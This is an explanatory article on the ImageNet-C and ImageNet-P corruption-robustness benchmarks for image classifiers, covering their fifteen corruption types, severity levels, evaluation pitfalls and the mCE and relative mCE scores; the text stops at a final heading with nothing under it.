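# Common-corruption benchmarks for image classifiers and their use in data augmentation

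## What corruption robustness is and why it is measured

Corruption robustness is an image classifier's ability to label images correctly when blur, noise, fog, heavy compression or similar effects degrade them. The usual test is ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately degraded photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it together with ImageNet-P, a set of image sequences used to check whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly.

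An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and predict the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights over many passes through a set of labelled examples, so that the correct label gets the highest score more often.

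Most of this research uses images from ImageNet, a database of hand-labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006. The part used for classification has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images held out for testing. A classifier's clean error is the share of these unaltered test images that it gets wrong. AlexNet, the 2012 network that first drew wide attention to deep learning for images, has a clean error of 43.5% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tables. ResNet-50, a much deeper network from a few years later, has a clean error of 23.9%.

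Clean error is a good guide to a classifier's performance in use only if the images it receives resemble those in the test set. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Image quality is almost certain to differ because of how the datasets were made. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) points out that researchers typically collected images from online search, where uploaders had already judged them fit to share, and then filtered out the poor ones. Everyday photos, such as those taken on a phone in a dim room, are not filtered this way. Studies therefore often report both ordinary performance and performance under distribution shift. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), for example, uses the clean test set for the first and ImageNet-C for the second.

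The obvious way to make a classifier more robust to corruption is data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images. Cropping and mirroring are standard, since a mirrored photo of a dog still shows a dog. Adding blurred or noisy copies is a small extension of this. Much of the work on ImageNet-C is about whether such training helps only with the alterations it used or also with others.

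In the 2019 results, ResNet-50's error rose from 23.9% on clean images to about 71% under Gaussian noise (random grain of the kind that appears in low light), averaged over five strengths. Under changes of brightness it rose only to about 32%. The figures for corrupted images are calculated from the ratios to AlexNet's error that Hendrycks and Dietterich report. People, by contrast, still recognize images with such corruptions very accurately, according to *MoireDB* (2025), which describes a set of synthetic images for making classifiers more robust.

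Much newer systems also lose accuracy on poor photographs. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested whether four vision-language models (systems that describe images in words) could identify products in 1,859 photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, was right on 98% of the flawless photographs, 75% of the flawed ones, and 69% of those with several flaws. These figures are not comparable with ImageNet-C scores because the task was captioning and the flaws included bad framing and rotation. However, they come from real photographs taken by people who rely on such tools to read food labels and tell household products apart.

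### Three definitions of robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich begin with a classifier $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images $x$ with correct labels $y$. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that the prediction matches the label, $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$, which is one minus the clean error. They then add a set $C$ of corruptions, each a function $c$ that turns an image into a worse one. Corruption robustness is

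$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

In words: pick a corruption, apply it to the test images, measure the accuracy, and average over corruptions. (The paper prints $f(c(x)=y)$, with a bracket in the wrong place.)

The formula keeps the original label $y$ after the corruption, so it works only if the object is still recognisable. If nobody could recognise the object, a wrong answer reveals little about the classifier's robustness. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out the strongest of the five severities because it often hides the object. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of how well vision-language models state their own uncertainty, drops zoom blur and motion blur because they may change what the picture means.

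Perturbation robustness uses a set $\mathcal{E}$ of much milder changes $\varepsilon$, such as sliding the image sideways by a pixel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x))\right]$$

The comparison is now between the prediction on the changed image and the prediction on the original. It no longer uses the label $y$, so matching predictions count as agreement even if they are wrong.

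Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of numbers added to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is a small limit on that size. With $p=\infty$, each pixel value must change by less than $b$. The measure is the accuracy that remains after an opponent who knows the classifier has chosen the most damaging $\delta$. As written, the formula applies the same $\delta$ to every image, but most attacks compute a separate one for each, which puts the minimum inside the probability and makes the test harder.

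One photograph of a toucan and three hypothetical networks are enough to show how much these quantities can differ. Each network's classes include "toucan" and "hornbill".

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | toucan | hornbill | toucan |
| Fog, motion blur, impulse noise | toucan each time | hornbill each time | hornbill each time |
| Shifted by 1, 2, 3, 4 pixels | toucan, hornbill, toucan, hornbill | hornbill each time | toucan, toucan, hornbill, hornbill |
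| Worst $\delta$ within the budget | hornbill | hornbill | toucan |
| Correct under corruption | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agreement under perturbation | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Correct in the worst case | no | no | yes |

Network A recognises the bird through fog and noise, but its prediction changes when the image shifts by two pixels. Network B is perfectly stable because it always gives the same wrong answer. It fails the adversarial test because the budget always includes $\delta=0$, where its answer is already wrong. Network C withstands every change to the pixel values within the budget $b$ but fails in fog, which changes most pixel values by much more than $b$. The three-pixel shift also defeats it, because a shift that a viewer barely notices can still turn dark pixels bright where the beak meets the sky.

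In real networks, the two kinds of robustness differ less sharply. On scales where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better, ResNet-18 scored 84.7 for errors under corruption and VGG-19, an older design, scored 88.9. VGG-19 did better on changes of prediction under perturbation, scoring 66.9 against 72.8 for ResNet-18. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions and less robust to perturbations. The perturbation result depends on the measure. Reshuffling among the five top-ranked labels got slightly worse (78.6 to 80.5), while changes of the top label alone became slightly rarer (66.9 to 65.1).

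Adversarial Logit Pairing is a training method intended to defend against adversarial changes to images. Researchers had already found a way around it before it was tested on a small-image version of ImageNet-P, where it still cut the rate of changed predictions by 41%. A method can fail against deliberate attacks and still help a good deal with disturbances that nobody designed, so a result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others.

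### The missing frequencies

The averages over $C$ and $\mathcal{E}$ need weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich write them as $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$ and $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{E}}(\varepsilon)$ and let them approximate how often each corruption or perturbation occurs in the real world. Written as a sum, corruption robustness is

$$\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{P}_C(c)\cdot\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)$$

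so a corruption that spoils one photograph in ten should count a hundred times as much as one that spoils one in a thousand. Nobody has measured these frequencies for photographs in general. The benchmark puts equal weights in their place. Each of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C supplies one fifteenth of the final score, after division by AlexNet's error on that type, and the 10 perturbation types in ImageNet-P likewise count equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their selection as frequently encountered in natural images, but they offer no counts. Later authors have mostly relied on judgement too: *Know What You do Not Know* includes JPEG compression as the most realistic of the 15 because such files are very common.

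Chiu and colleagues measured how often flaws occur in pictures that blind people had taken with a phone application. Five crowdworkers labeled each of 39,181 pictures, and a label was accepted when at least two of them chose it. A picture could have several labels. Blur appeared in 41.0% of the pictures, while 5.6% were too dark and 5.3% too bright. The most common flaw was bad framing, at 55.6%, which is not among ImageNet-C's corruptions. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to fifteen corruptions, six of which are forms of noise, snow, frost or fog. The workers had no specific label for any of these six, and all flaws outside the six named categories came to 0.8%. Workers may well have overlooked faint noise, but it is hard to justify equal weights from these figures.

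The weight given to each type of corruption can determine which network scores higher. Suppose one network classifies 50% of blurred photographs and 80% of badly lit ones correctly, while a second classifies 60% and 65% correctly. With equal weights, the first network scores higher, 65% to 62.5%. In Chiu and colleagues' collection, blur was about four times as common as bad lighting, and with weights of four to one the second network scores higher, 61% to 56%.

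Weighting every corruption type equally can also make some kinds of robustness count more than others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained networks on one corruption at a time and checked whether that made them more robust to another. Where it did, they called the two corruptions overlapping. The three noises, four blurs and pixelation in ImageNet-C overlapped most, so those eight types partly measure the same thing. In their tests, four networks built to withstand corruptions beat a standard ResNet-50 by 10 to 22 points on these eight types, but by 5 to 10 points on the other seven. They call the benchmark unbalanced because they see no reason to value robustness to blur above robustness to changes of lighting. There is such a reason for blind photographers, as the count of flaws shows, but the priorities could easily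 be reversed for a fixed outdoor camera.

The same flaw can lower accuracy more in one image collection than in another, so knowing how often each flaw occurs would not be enough to predict the loss. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) examined variants of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on two sets of images from blind and low-vision users. Blur lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average in one set and by 1 point in the other, while lighting problems lowered it by 23 and 8 points. To get a meaningful weighted average for a particular camera, an operator has to count the flaws in that camera's own pictures. The published score is better suited to comparing networks on a fixed list of corruptions than to predicting their accuracy in use.

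### From scattered studies to a shared test

Researchers knew before 2018 that simple distortions could defeat image classifiers, but each group made its own distorted images. In the studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich review, Hosseini and colleagues (2017) broke Google's commercial image-recognition service with impulse noise, which scatters coloured pixels over the picture. Dodge and Karam (2017) compared people with networks on Gaussian noise and blur, and Geirhos and colleagues (2017) compared them on noisy and elastically deformed images. Temel and colleagues built corrupted sets of traffic signs and everyday objects. Several groups also tried training on the distortions, with mixed results. Without a common set of images, an author could choose the distortions on which a new method did well, or change them from one paper to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed test to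 prevent this.

Research on corruption robustness in image classifiers had a precedent in speech recognition, where researchers had long concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind, and had shared datasets of noisy recordings. In computer vision, researchers had come to use "robustness" almost by default to mean resistance to adversarial attacks.

The benchmark exists in two versions. The first, from July 2018, paired ImageNet-C with Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes such as food, people and places, collected from technology companies including Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft. Icons-50 tested whether a classifier could recognise a class in an unfamiliar style, or an unfamiliar member of a class, such as a duck after training on other birds. A network trained on every style except Microsoft's labelled 58.3% of the Microsoft icons correctly. Because the icons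 are sharp, these tests don't measure the effect of poor image quality.

The 2019 version, which Hendrycks and Dietterich presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P and added the definition of perturbation robustness. It kept an experiment on unfamiliar members of a class in an appendix, now using photographs. It also kept ImageNet-C, the part that later work on data augmentation has used most.

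Hendrycks and Dietterich say both datasets are meant to measure performance on novel corruptions and perturbations. They note that people handle these without effort, for example when a new Instagram filter appears. This goal goes beyond the definitions, which average only over a given set $C$. The 15 types can stand in for novel corruptions only if the network has not been trained on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on them and ask researchers who do to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with cropping and mirroring, even though cropping resembles the sideways shifts in ImageNet-P. Compliance is voluntary, and because the code that generates the corruptions is public, anyone can add them to a training set.

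## Choosing and generating the corrupted images

All the corruptions in ImageNet-C, including fog and camera shake, are simulated. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a function for each of the 15 corruption types and applied it to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five severities, producing 3.75 million images. They released both the code and the images, so testers can either download the images or generate them again. For some networks, this choice changes the score by tens of percentage points.

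### The fifteen corruption types

The corruption types fall into four groups. In the table, colour values run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the main setting in the released code for each severity from 1 to 5.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | What the code does | Setting at severities 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | grain in low light | adds a random number to every colour value | standard deviation 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
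| | Shot noise | light arriving as separate photons | replaces each value with a random count around it | photons at full brightness 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| | Impulse noise | bit errors | sets random colour values to 0 or 1 | share of values 3, 6, 9, 17, 27% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a lens out of focus | averages over a disc | radius 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 pixels |
| | Glass blur | a view through frosted glass | swaps nearby pixels, with a slight blur before and after | largest shift 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 pixels |
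| | Motion blur | a fast-moving camera | smears the image along a line at a random angle | spread of the smear 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 pixels |
| | Zoom blur | a camera rushing towards the object | averages a series of enlarged copies | largest enlargement about 10, 15, 20, 25, 30% |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | lays streaked random flakes over a whitened image | several settings change together |
| | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | blends in part of a photograph of frost | weight of the frost 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 |
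| | Fog | fog in front of the object | adds a random cloud pattern | strength 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| | Brightness | changing daylight | raises the brightness of every pixel | increase 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | flat lighting | pulls all values towards the image's average | remaining contrast 40, 30, 20, 10, 5% |
| | Elastic transformation | stretching or squeezing of small regions | moves pixels along a smooth random pattern | several settings change together |
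| | Pixelation | an enlarged low-resolution image | shrinks the image and enlarges it again | reduced side length 60, 50, 40, 30, 25% |
| | JPEG | lossy compression | saves the image at low quality | quality 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

For Gaussian noise, the code draws a separate random number $\epsilon$ for the red, green and blue value of each pixel and computes

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

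where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the table and "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. At severity 5, a typical change is more than a third of the distance from black to white.

An unfocused lens spreads each point of light into a disc. The defocus function imitates this by replacing each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disc around it. The disc's edge is slightly softened, and the largest disc is 21 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide.

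Fog takes more work. The diamond-square algorithm builds a cloud pattern from coarse to fine, starting with values at the corners of a square grid. It gives the centre of each square the average of the four corners plus a random offset, and then gives the midpoint of each side the average of its neighbours plus another offset. The grid is now twice as fine. The algorithm divides the range of the offsets by a decay factor $d$ and repeats both steps until every pixel has a value. The code rescales the result to a pattern $F$ between 0 and 1 and computes

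$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\left((x+aF)\cdot\frac{m}{m+a}\right)$$

where $m$ is the highest colour value in the original image and $a$ is the strength of the fog. The pairs $(a,d)$ for the five severities are (1.5, 2), (2, 2), (2.5, 1.7), (2.5, 1.5) and (3, 1.4). If $m=1$, the last factor leaves 40% of the original contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 have the same strength and differ only in $d$; a smaller $d$ makes the cloud more ragged. The fog is no thicker in front of distant objects than near ones, which a later dataset, 3D Common Corruptions, corrects by estimating depth.

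Pixelation at severity 5 shrinks the image from 224 to 56 pixels a side and enlarges it again, so each remaining pixel becomes a 4 × 4 block. JPEG compression divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding is coarser at lower quality settings and usually coarser for fine detail.

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast can be high or low and that brightness varies with daylight, but their functions only raise brightness and lower contrast. None simply darkens the image, so the benchmark represents poor light only through noise. The blind photographers in Chiu and colleagues' collection took slightly more pictures that were too dark than too bright.

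### Validation corruptions and smaller editions

Adjusting a method until its ImageNet-C score improves fits the method to the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply one extra corruption per group for tuning. Speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, giving less weight to those farther away. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker. Applied at five severities, these four corruptions produce another million images.

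Of the four, speckle noise closely resembles the three noise types in the test, and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur. Tuning a method on them partly prepares it for the test, so good results on the 15 test types are weaker evidence about unfamiliar corruptions than the separation between tuning and test types suggests. Researchers later built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions chosen to differ from the original ones. Some studies, including *SwordBench*, evaluate on all 19 types and must tune on something else.

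Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide smaller editions: CIFAR-10-C, Tiny ImageNet-C and a version of ImageNet-C at 64 × 64 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the 15 types at five severities give 750,000 images. Testing on these smaller images takes much less computation. They also provide a larger edition for Inception networks, which take bigger images than most networks.

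The same severity number can represent a weaker corruption in CIFAR-10-C than in ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in the CIFAR-10-C code has a standard deviation of 0.10, little more than the weakest in ImageNet-C. The contrast results in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) also suggest a difference in strength. At severity 5, an ordinarily trained network classified 85.7% of the CIFAR-10-C images correctly, while another such network classified only 9.7% of the corrupted ImageNet images correctly. CIFAR-10 is an easier task, but accuracy on clean images differed far less, at about 95% and 76%.

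### From photograph to test image

The released code resizes each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224 pixels, and then applies the corruption. Corrupting the photograph before resizing it changes the strength of many corruptions. For example, if a tester adds Gaussian noise at severity 5 to a photograph whose shorter side is 512 pixels and then halves its width and height, each new pixel averages four old ones. This halves the standard deviation of independent noise from 0.38 to 0.19, which is roughly the noise of severity 3, ignoring the effect of clipping. Corrupting first is closer to what happens in a camera, where noise arises at full resolution, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with published ones.

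A similar mistake can occur when loading the released files. Many evaluation scripts resize every image to 256 pixels and then crop it to 224. If a file is already 224 pixels wide, enlarging it smooths the noise a little and cropping it throws away 23% of the picture. The network should receive the file at its existing size.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) packaged the corruption functions as imagecorruptions, a Python library released with *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, their study of object detectors in bad weather. One call takes an image, the name of a corruption and a severity, and returns the corrupted image. The library covers all 19 types and accepts images of different sizes and shapes, while the original code was written for 224-pixel squares. Some settings are in pixels, so their size relative to the image depends on its resolution. The 21-pixel disc of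 the strongest defocus blur spans 9% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 3% of one that is 640 pixels wide.

Most functions also draw random numbers, for example to give each image its own fog, so a second run produces slightly different images and a slightly different score. For 50,000 images, the standard error from new random draws is at most 0.22 percentage points for one corruption at one severity. For 500 images it can reach 2.2 points, enough to reverse a close comparison. A fixed random seed prevents this variation, but one seed for the whole run isn't always enough, since programs that load images in parallel may process them in a different order each time. It is safer to give each corrupted image its own seed, derived from the file name, the corruption and the severity.

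Testers who cannot run the full set of corrupted images can use a smaller one. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a round-robin scheme that gives each image one corruption at one severity. With 50,000 images and 75 combinations, each combination gets about 667 images. The overall average remains precise, but the accuracy on a single combination has a standard error of up to 1.9 percentage points.

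### Released files or images made in memory

The 3.75 million images in ImageNet-C would fill about 564 gigabytes uncompressed at this size. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEGs, at quality 85 in the released code, so every image has slight compression in addition to its named corruption.

To measure how much this matters, Ford and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on ordinary ImageNet images and another on images with added Gaussian noise of varying strength. They tested both on the released files and on images they corrupted in memory with the same public code. The first five rows below give accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

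| Corruption | In memory: ordinary | In memory: noise-trained | Released files: ordinary | Released files: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Fog, severity 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
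| Fog, severity 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

Training with noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 percentage points when the test images were corrupted in memory, but by less than 4 points when they were read from the compressed files. At severity 5, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 57% on the in-memory images and 10% on the files. It identified one noisy image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence but classified the compressed copy as a submarine, although people can hardly see the difference. Under light fog, which network was more accurate depended on which version of the images was used.

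The network had probably learned one specific kind of noise. In the training images, each pixel's random change was independent of its neighbour's. JPEG compression removes some of the finest grain and makes the errors within each block correlated. The ordinary network had never relied on the texture of the noise and lost only 4 points. Ford and colleagues attributed the differences to compression, but they compared two complete ways of preparing the images, so a difference in resizing could also have contributed.

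These results are from 2019 and cover a single type of network, but they are reason enough to state which images a score comes from. Ford and colleagues could not install everything needed for motion blur, snow and frost, so their averages for images corrupted in memory cover fewer corruption types than their averages for the files, and only results for individual corruptions can be compared fairly. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its files store the pixel values without JPEG compression.

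The released ImageNet-C files are arguably the more realistic test of noise, because a phone also compresses a picture after its sensor adds the noise. A gain that disappears under light compression would be of little use on such photographs.

### What a severity level means

Within each corruption type, a higher severity level usually means a stronger change, but not always, and the five levels are not comparable across types. Becker and colleagues applied the corruption functions to photographs from COCO, an object detection dataset, and measured how much each result differed from the original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels whenever the average squared difference between pixels grows tenfold, so lower values mean stronger changes.

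| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| JPEG | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

By this measure, the weakest frost changes an image far more than the strongest JPEG compression. Frost is slightly milder at severity 4 than at severity 3. The two lowest levels of elastic transformation are the strongest, because they shift large parts of the image while the higher levels ripple small areas. Accuracy can therefore rise with severity for reasons unrelated to the network.

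PSNR is a poor guide to how hard an image is to recognise. Brightness changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise does at every level, yet Ford and colleagues' ordinary network classified 68.6% of the brightened images correctly and only 40.3% of the noisy ones. Becker and colleagues also used LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of a neural network. On that scale, the strongest JPEG compression and the strongest frost are almost equal, at 0.416 and 0.434. Becker and colleagues say that all their measures describe distortion, and warn against using them to judge how difficult the task is.

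Measuring a few outputs before the full run can catch software errors. ARNIQA, a system for judging image quality, also has a function called Gaussian blur, but its first level leaves the image unchanged, while ImageNet-C's first level blurs it visibly. Five of the 24 functions from ARNIQA, including impulse noise and quantisation, produced no measured change at any level. Its JPEG function scored 4.9 decibels at the mildest setting, worse than ImageNet-C's strongest noise. Impulse noise should change pixels and mild compression should not ruin an image, so the program probably passed images to the functions incorrectly.

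### Does the label survive severity 5?

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". The highest severities are a particular problem for *SwordBench*, which leaves out severity 5. Each method it tests removes the direction in a network's internal representation that stands for the corruption, and the benchmark measures how much of the lost accuracy this restores. If the corruption has hidden the object, no method can restore the accuracy. In tests on SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, the best methods recovered about 7% of the lost accuracy under shot noise and 19% under glass blur. These figures alone don't show whether the methods were weak or the images had lost the necessary detail.

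A network that often picks the right one of 1,000 classes must be detecting some trace of the object, so high accuracy can show that corrupted images are still identifiable. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network scored 57% under the strongest Gaussian noise when it was applied in memory, so at least about half of those images still contained enough information to identify the class. The same network scored 10% on the compressed files, but the two sets look nearly identical, so the low score doesn't show that the information was lost. Their better result for the strongest contrast reduction was 9.7%, which doesn't establish whether most of those images are still identifiable. Only people can determine that, by labelling a sample. With 200 images for each corruption, the standard error would be at most 3.5 percentage points.

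The answer also depends on how fine-grained the classes are. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and strong pixelation may leave a dog recognisable as a dog but erase the details that distinguish a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. For object detection, the label also includes the object's position. Becker and colleagues point out that elastic transformation moves the object but not its bounding box, so a detector can lose points even when it locates the object correctly.

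Dropping severity 5 for every corruption discards even the strongest brightness change, which leaves most objects recognizable. The average also can no longer be compared with published scores. Reporting each severity separately keeps the results comparable and lets readers ignore the levels they consider unfair.

### Choosing corruptions for a particular use

Few cameras encounter all 15 corruptions. Becker and colleagues sort them by source and visible effect to help check which ones matter. The possible sources are the surroundings, the sensor and lens, the camera's image processing, and data transfer. Combining source and effect gives 12 groups. The three noises form one group and the four blurs another, both from the sensor and lens. Snow, frost and fog form a third, from the surroundings. Brightness, contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG each have their own group, usually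 with image processing as the source.

This leaves four groups without any of the 15 types: colour errors, objects blocking the view, faults that appear only over time in video, and system failures, such as a damaged cable or faulty memory. Saturate, one of the validation corruptions, covers colour errors. System failures matter for industrial cameras, and in Becker and colleagues' tests they disrupted detectors abruptly, in ways the usual corruptions did not reproduce. The sorting also explains why good results on one blur may not extend to another. Defocus depends on distance and aperture, while motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open, so the two blurs have different shapes even when the images look alike.

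The taxonomy can thus be used to argue that a test includes a corruption from every stage that could fail, but not to estimate how often each failure happens or to justify a particular weighting. Some assignments are also debatable. For example, glass blur is classed as a lens problem, although frosted glass is normally in front of the camera. Becker and colleagues treat such assignments as conventions.

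In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to choose the corruptions. Their software, DeepBench, gives GPT-4o a short description of the application and a list of possible image changes, and GPT-4o selects from the list and explains its choices. They tried this for medical images, driving, manufacturing, faces, satellite images and handheld photographs of food. For each application, they repeated the request ten times and kept the changes selected in a majority of runs. GPT-4o chose brightness and contrast for almost every application, clouds for satellite images and grid-like warping for manufacturing, and it never chose rain for medical images.

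Koddenbrock and colleagues checked the selections against their own lists of changes that obviously belong or obviously don't, and report full agreement. This rules out absurd choices, but the test is easy to pass. They ran GPT-4o at its least random setting, so agreement among the ten runs shows mainly that the procedure is repeatable. They did not compare the selections with flaws in pictures from working cameras. Another weakness is that they asked GPT-4o for advice on data augmentation. It accordingly recommended mirroring faces to make the training data more varied, and although mirrored faces may be useful in training, they aren't a fault that a camera produces.

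Their results do show that models rank differently in different applications. The smaller ViT-B/32 made 16% fewer errors than a larger version of CLIP on corrupted driving images but 51% more on corrupted food photographs, after averaging the ratios over the corruptions. However, the images and classes changed along with the corruptions, so GPT-4o's selection of corruptions may have had little to do with the difference in ranking. A clearer test would be to apply both the tailored and the standard corruptions to the same photographs and check whether the ranking changes.

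With either approach, the tester still has to count the flaws in the camera's own pictures. A flaw that affects one picture in a hundred has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 400, but one that affects one in a thousand has only a 33% chance. The taxonomy or a language model can supply candidates for those rarer flaws, and the tester has to decide from knowledge of the equipment which are plausible. None of the corruption functions reproduces bad framing, so a tester who cares about it has to crop the images or collect real examples.

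## Scoring accuracy and stability

A full run on ImageNet-C produces 76 error rates for one classifier, the clean error and one rate for each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them into two summary scores, the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. ImageNet-P has separate scores that measure how much the classifier's predictions change.

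### Corruption error and mCE

Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the five rates for one type and divides the sum by AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

In a hypothetical example, AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the images at a corruption's five severities, while a newer model misclassifies 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80%. The sums are 350 and 265, so the newer model's corruption error is 265/350, or 75.7%, meaning it makes about three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet. Dividing at each severity first and then averaging the five ratios would instead give 73.6%.

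AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a network that does worse scores above 100%, so mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's rather than the percentage of images a network gets wrong. A network's actual error rate on a corruption type is its corruption error multiplied by AlexNet's average error on that type. Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's errors in an appendix, and the evaluation code on MMPretrain's *corruption error* page stores the same 15 numbers to six decimal places. For JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77% and AlexNet's error is 60.7%, so ResNet-50 gets about 46.7% of those images wrong. Across all 15 types, ResNet-50's average error is 61.0%, compared with an mCE of 76.7%. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) converts the results of earlier papers to accuracy in this way.

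Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's because some types are much harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. They add that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates. But the choice of baseline can change which of two models ranks first. Suppose a test contains only those two corruptions. Model X misclassifies 60% of the noisy images and 30% of the brightened ones, and model Y misclassifies 52% and 36%. Y has the lower average error, at 44% versus 45%. After division by AlexNet's errors, X has the lower mCE, at 59.1% versus 60.0%, because a percentage point of error under brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise.

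### Relative mCE

A network can have a low mCE because it is accurate in general or because corruption does it little harm. Relative mCE counts only the errors that corruption adds. For one corruption type it is

$$\text{Relative }\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

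and the relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types.

In the invented example, suppose the clean error is 43.5% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer model. At the five severities, the newer model's error rises by 6, 16, 26, 41 and 56 points, 145 in total, and AlexNet's rises by 6.5, 16.5, 26.5, 36.5 and 46.5 points, 132.5 in total. The newer model is more accurate at every severity, but its total rise in error is larger, so its relative corruption error is 145/132.5, or about 109%.

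Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted only once, after the summation. That reading would give 78.6% in the example and reverse the conclusion. Their tables show that the clean error is subtracted at every severity. For ResNet-50 under JPEG compression, this gives about 133%, which matches the printed 132% apart from rounding, while subtracting it once gives about 81%. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) avoids the ambiguity by writing the subtraction inside the average.

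### Did robustness improve from AlexNet to ResNet?

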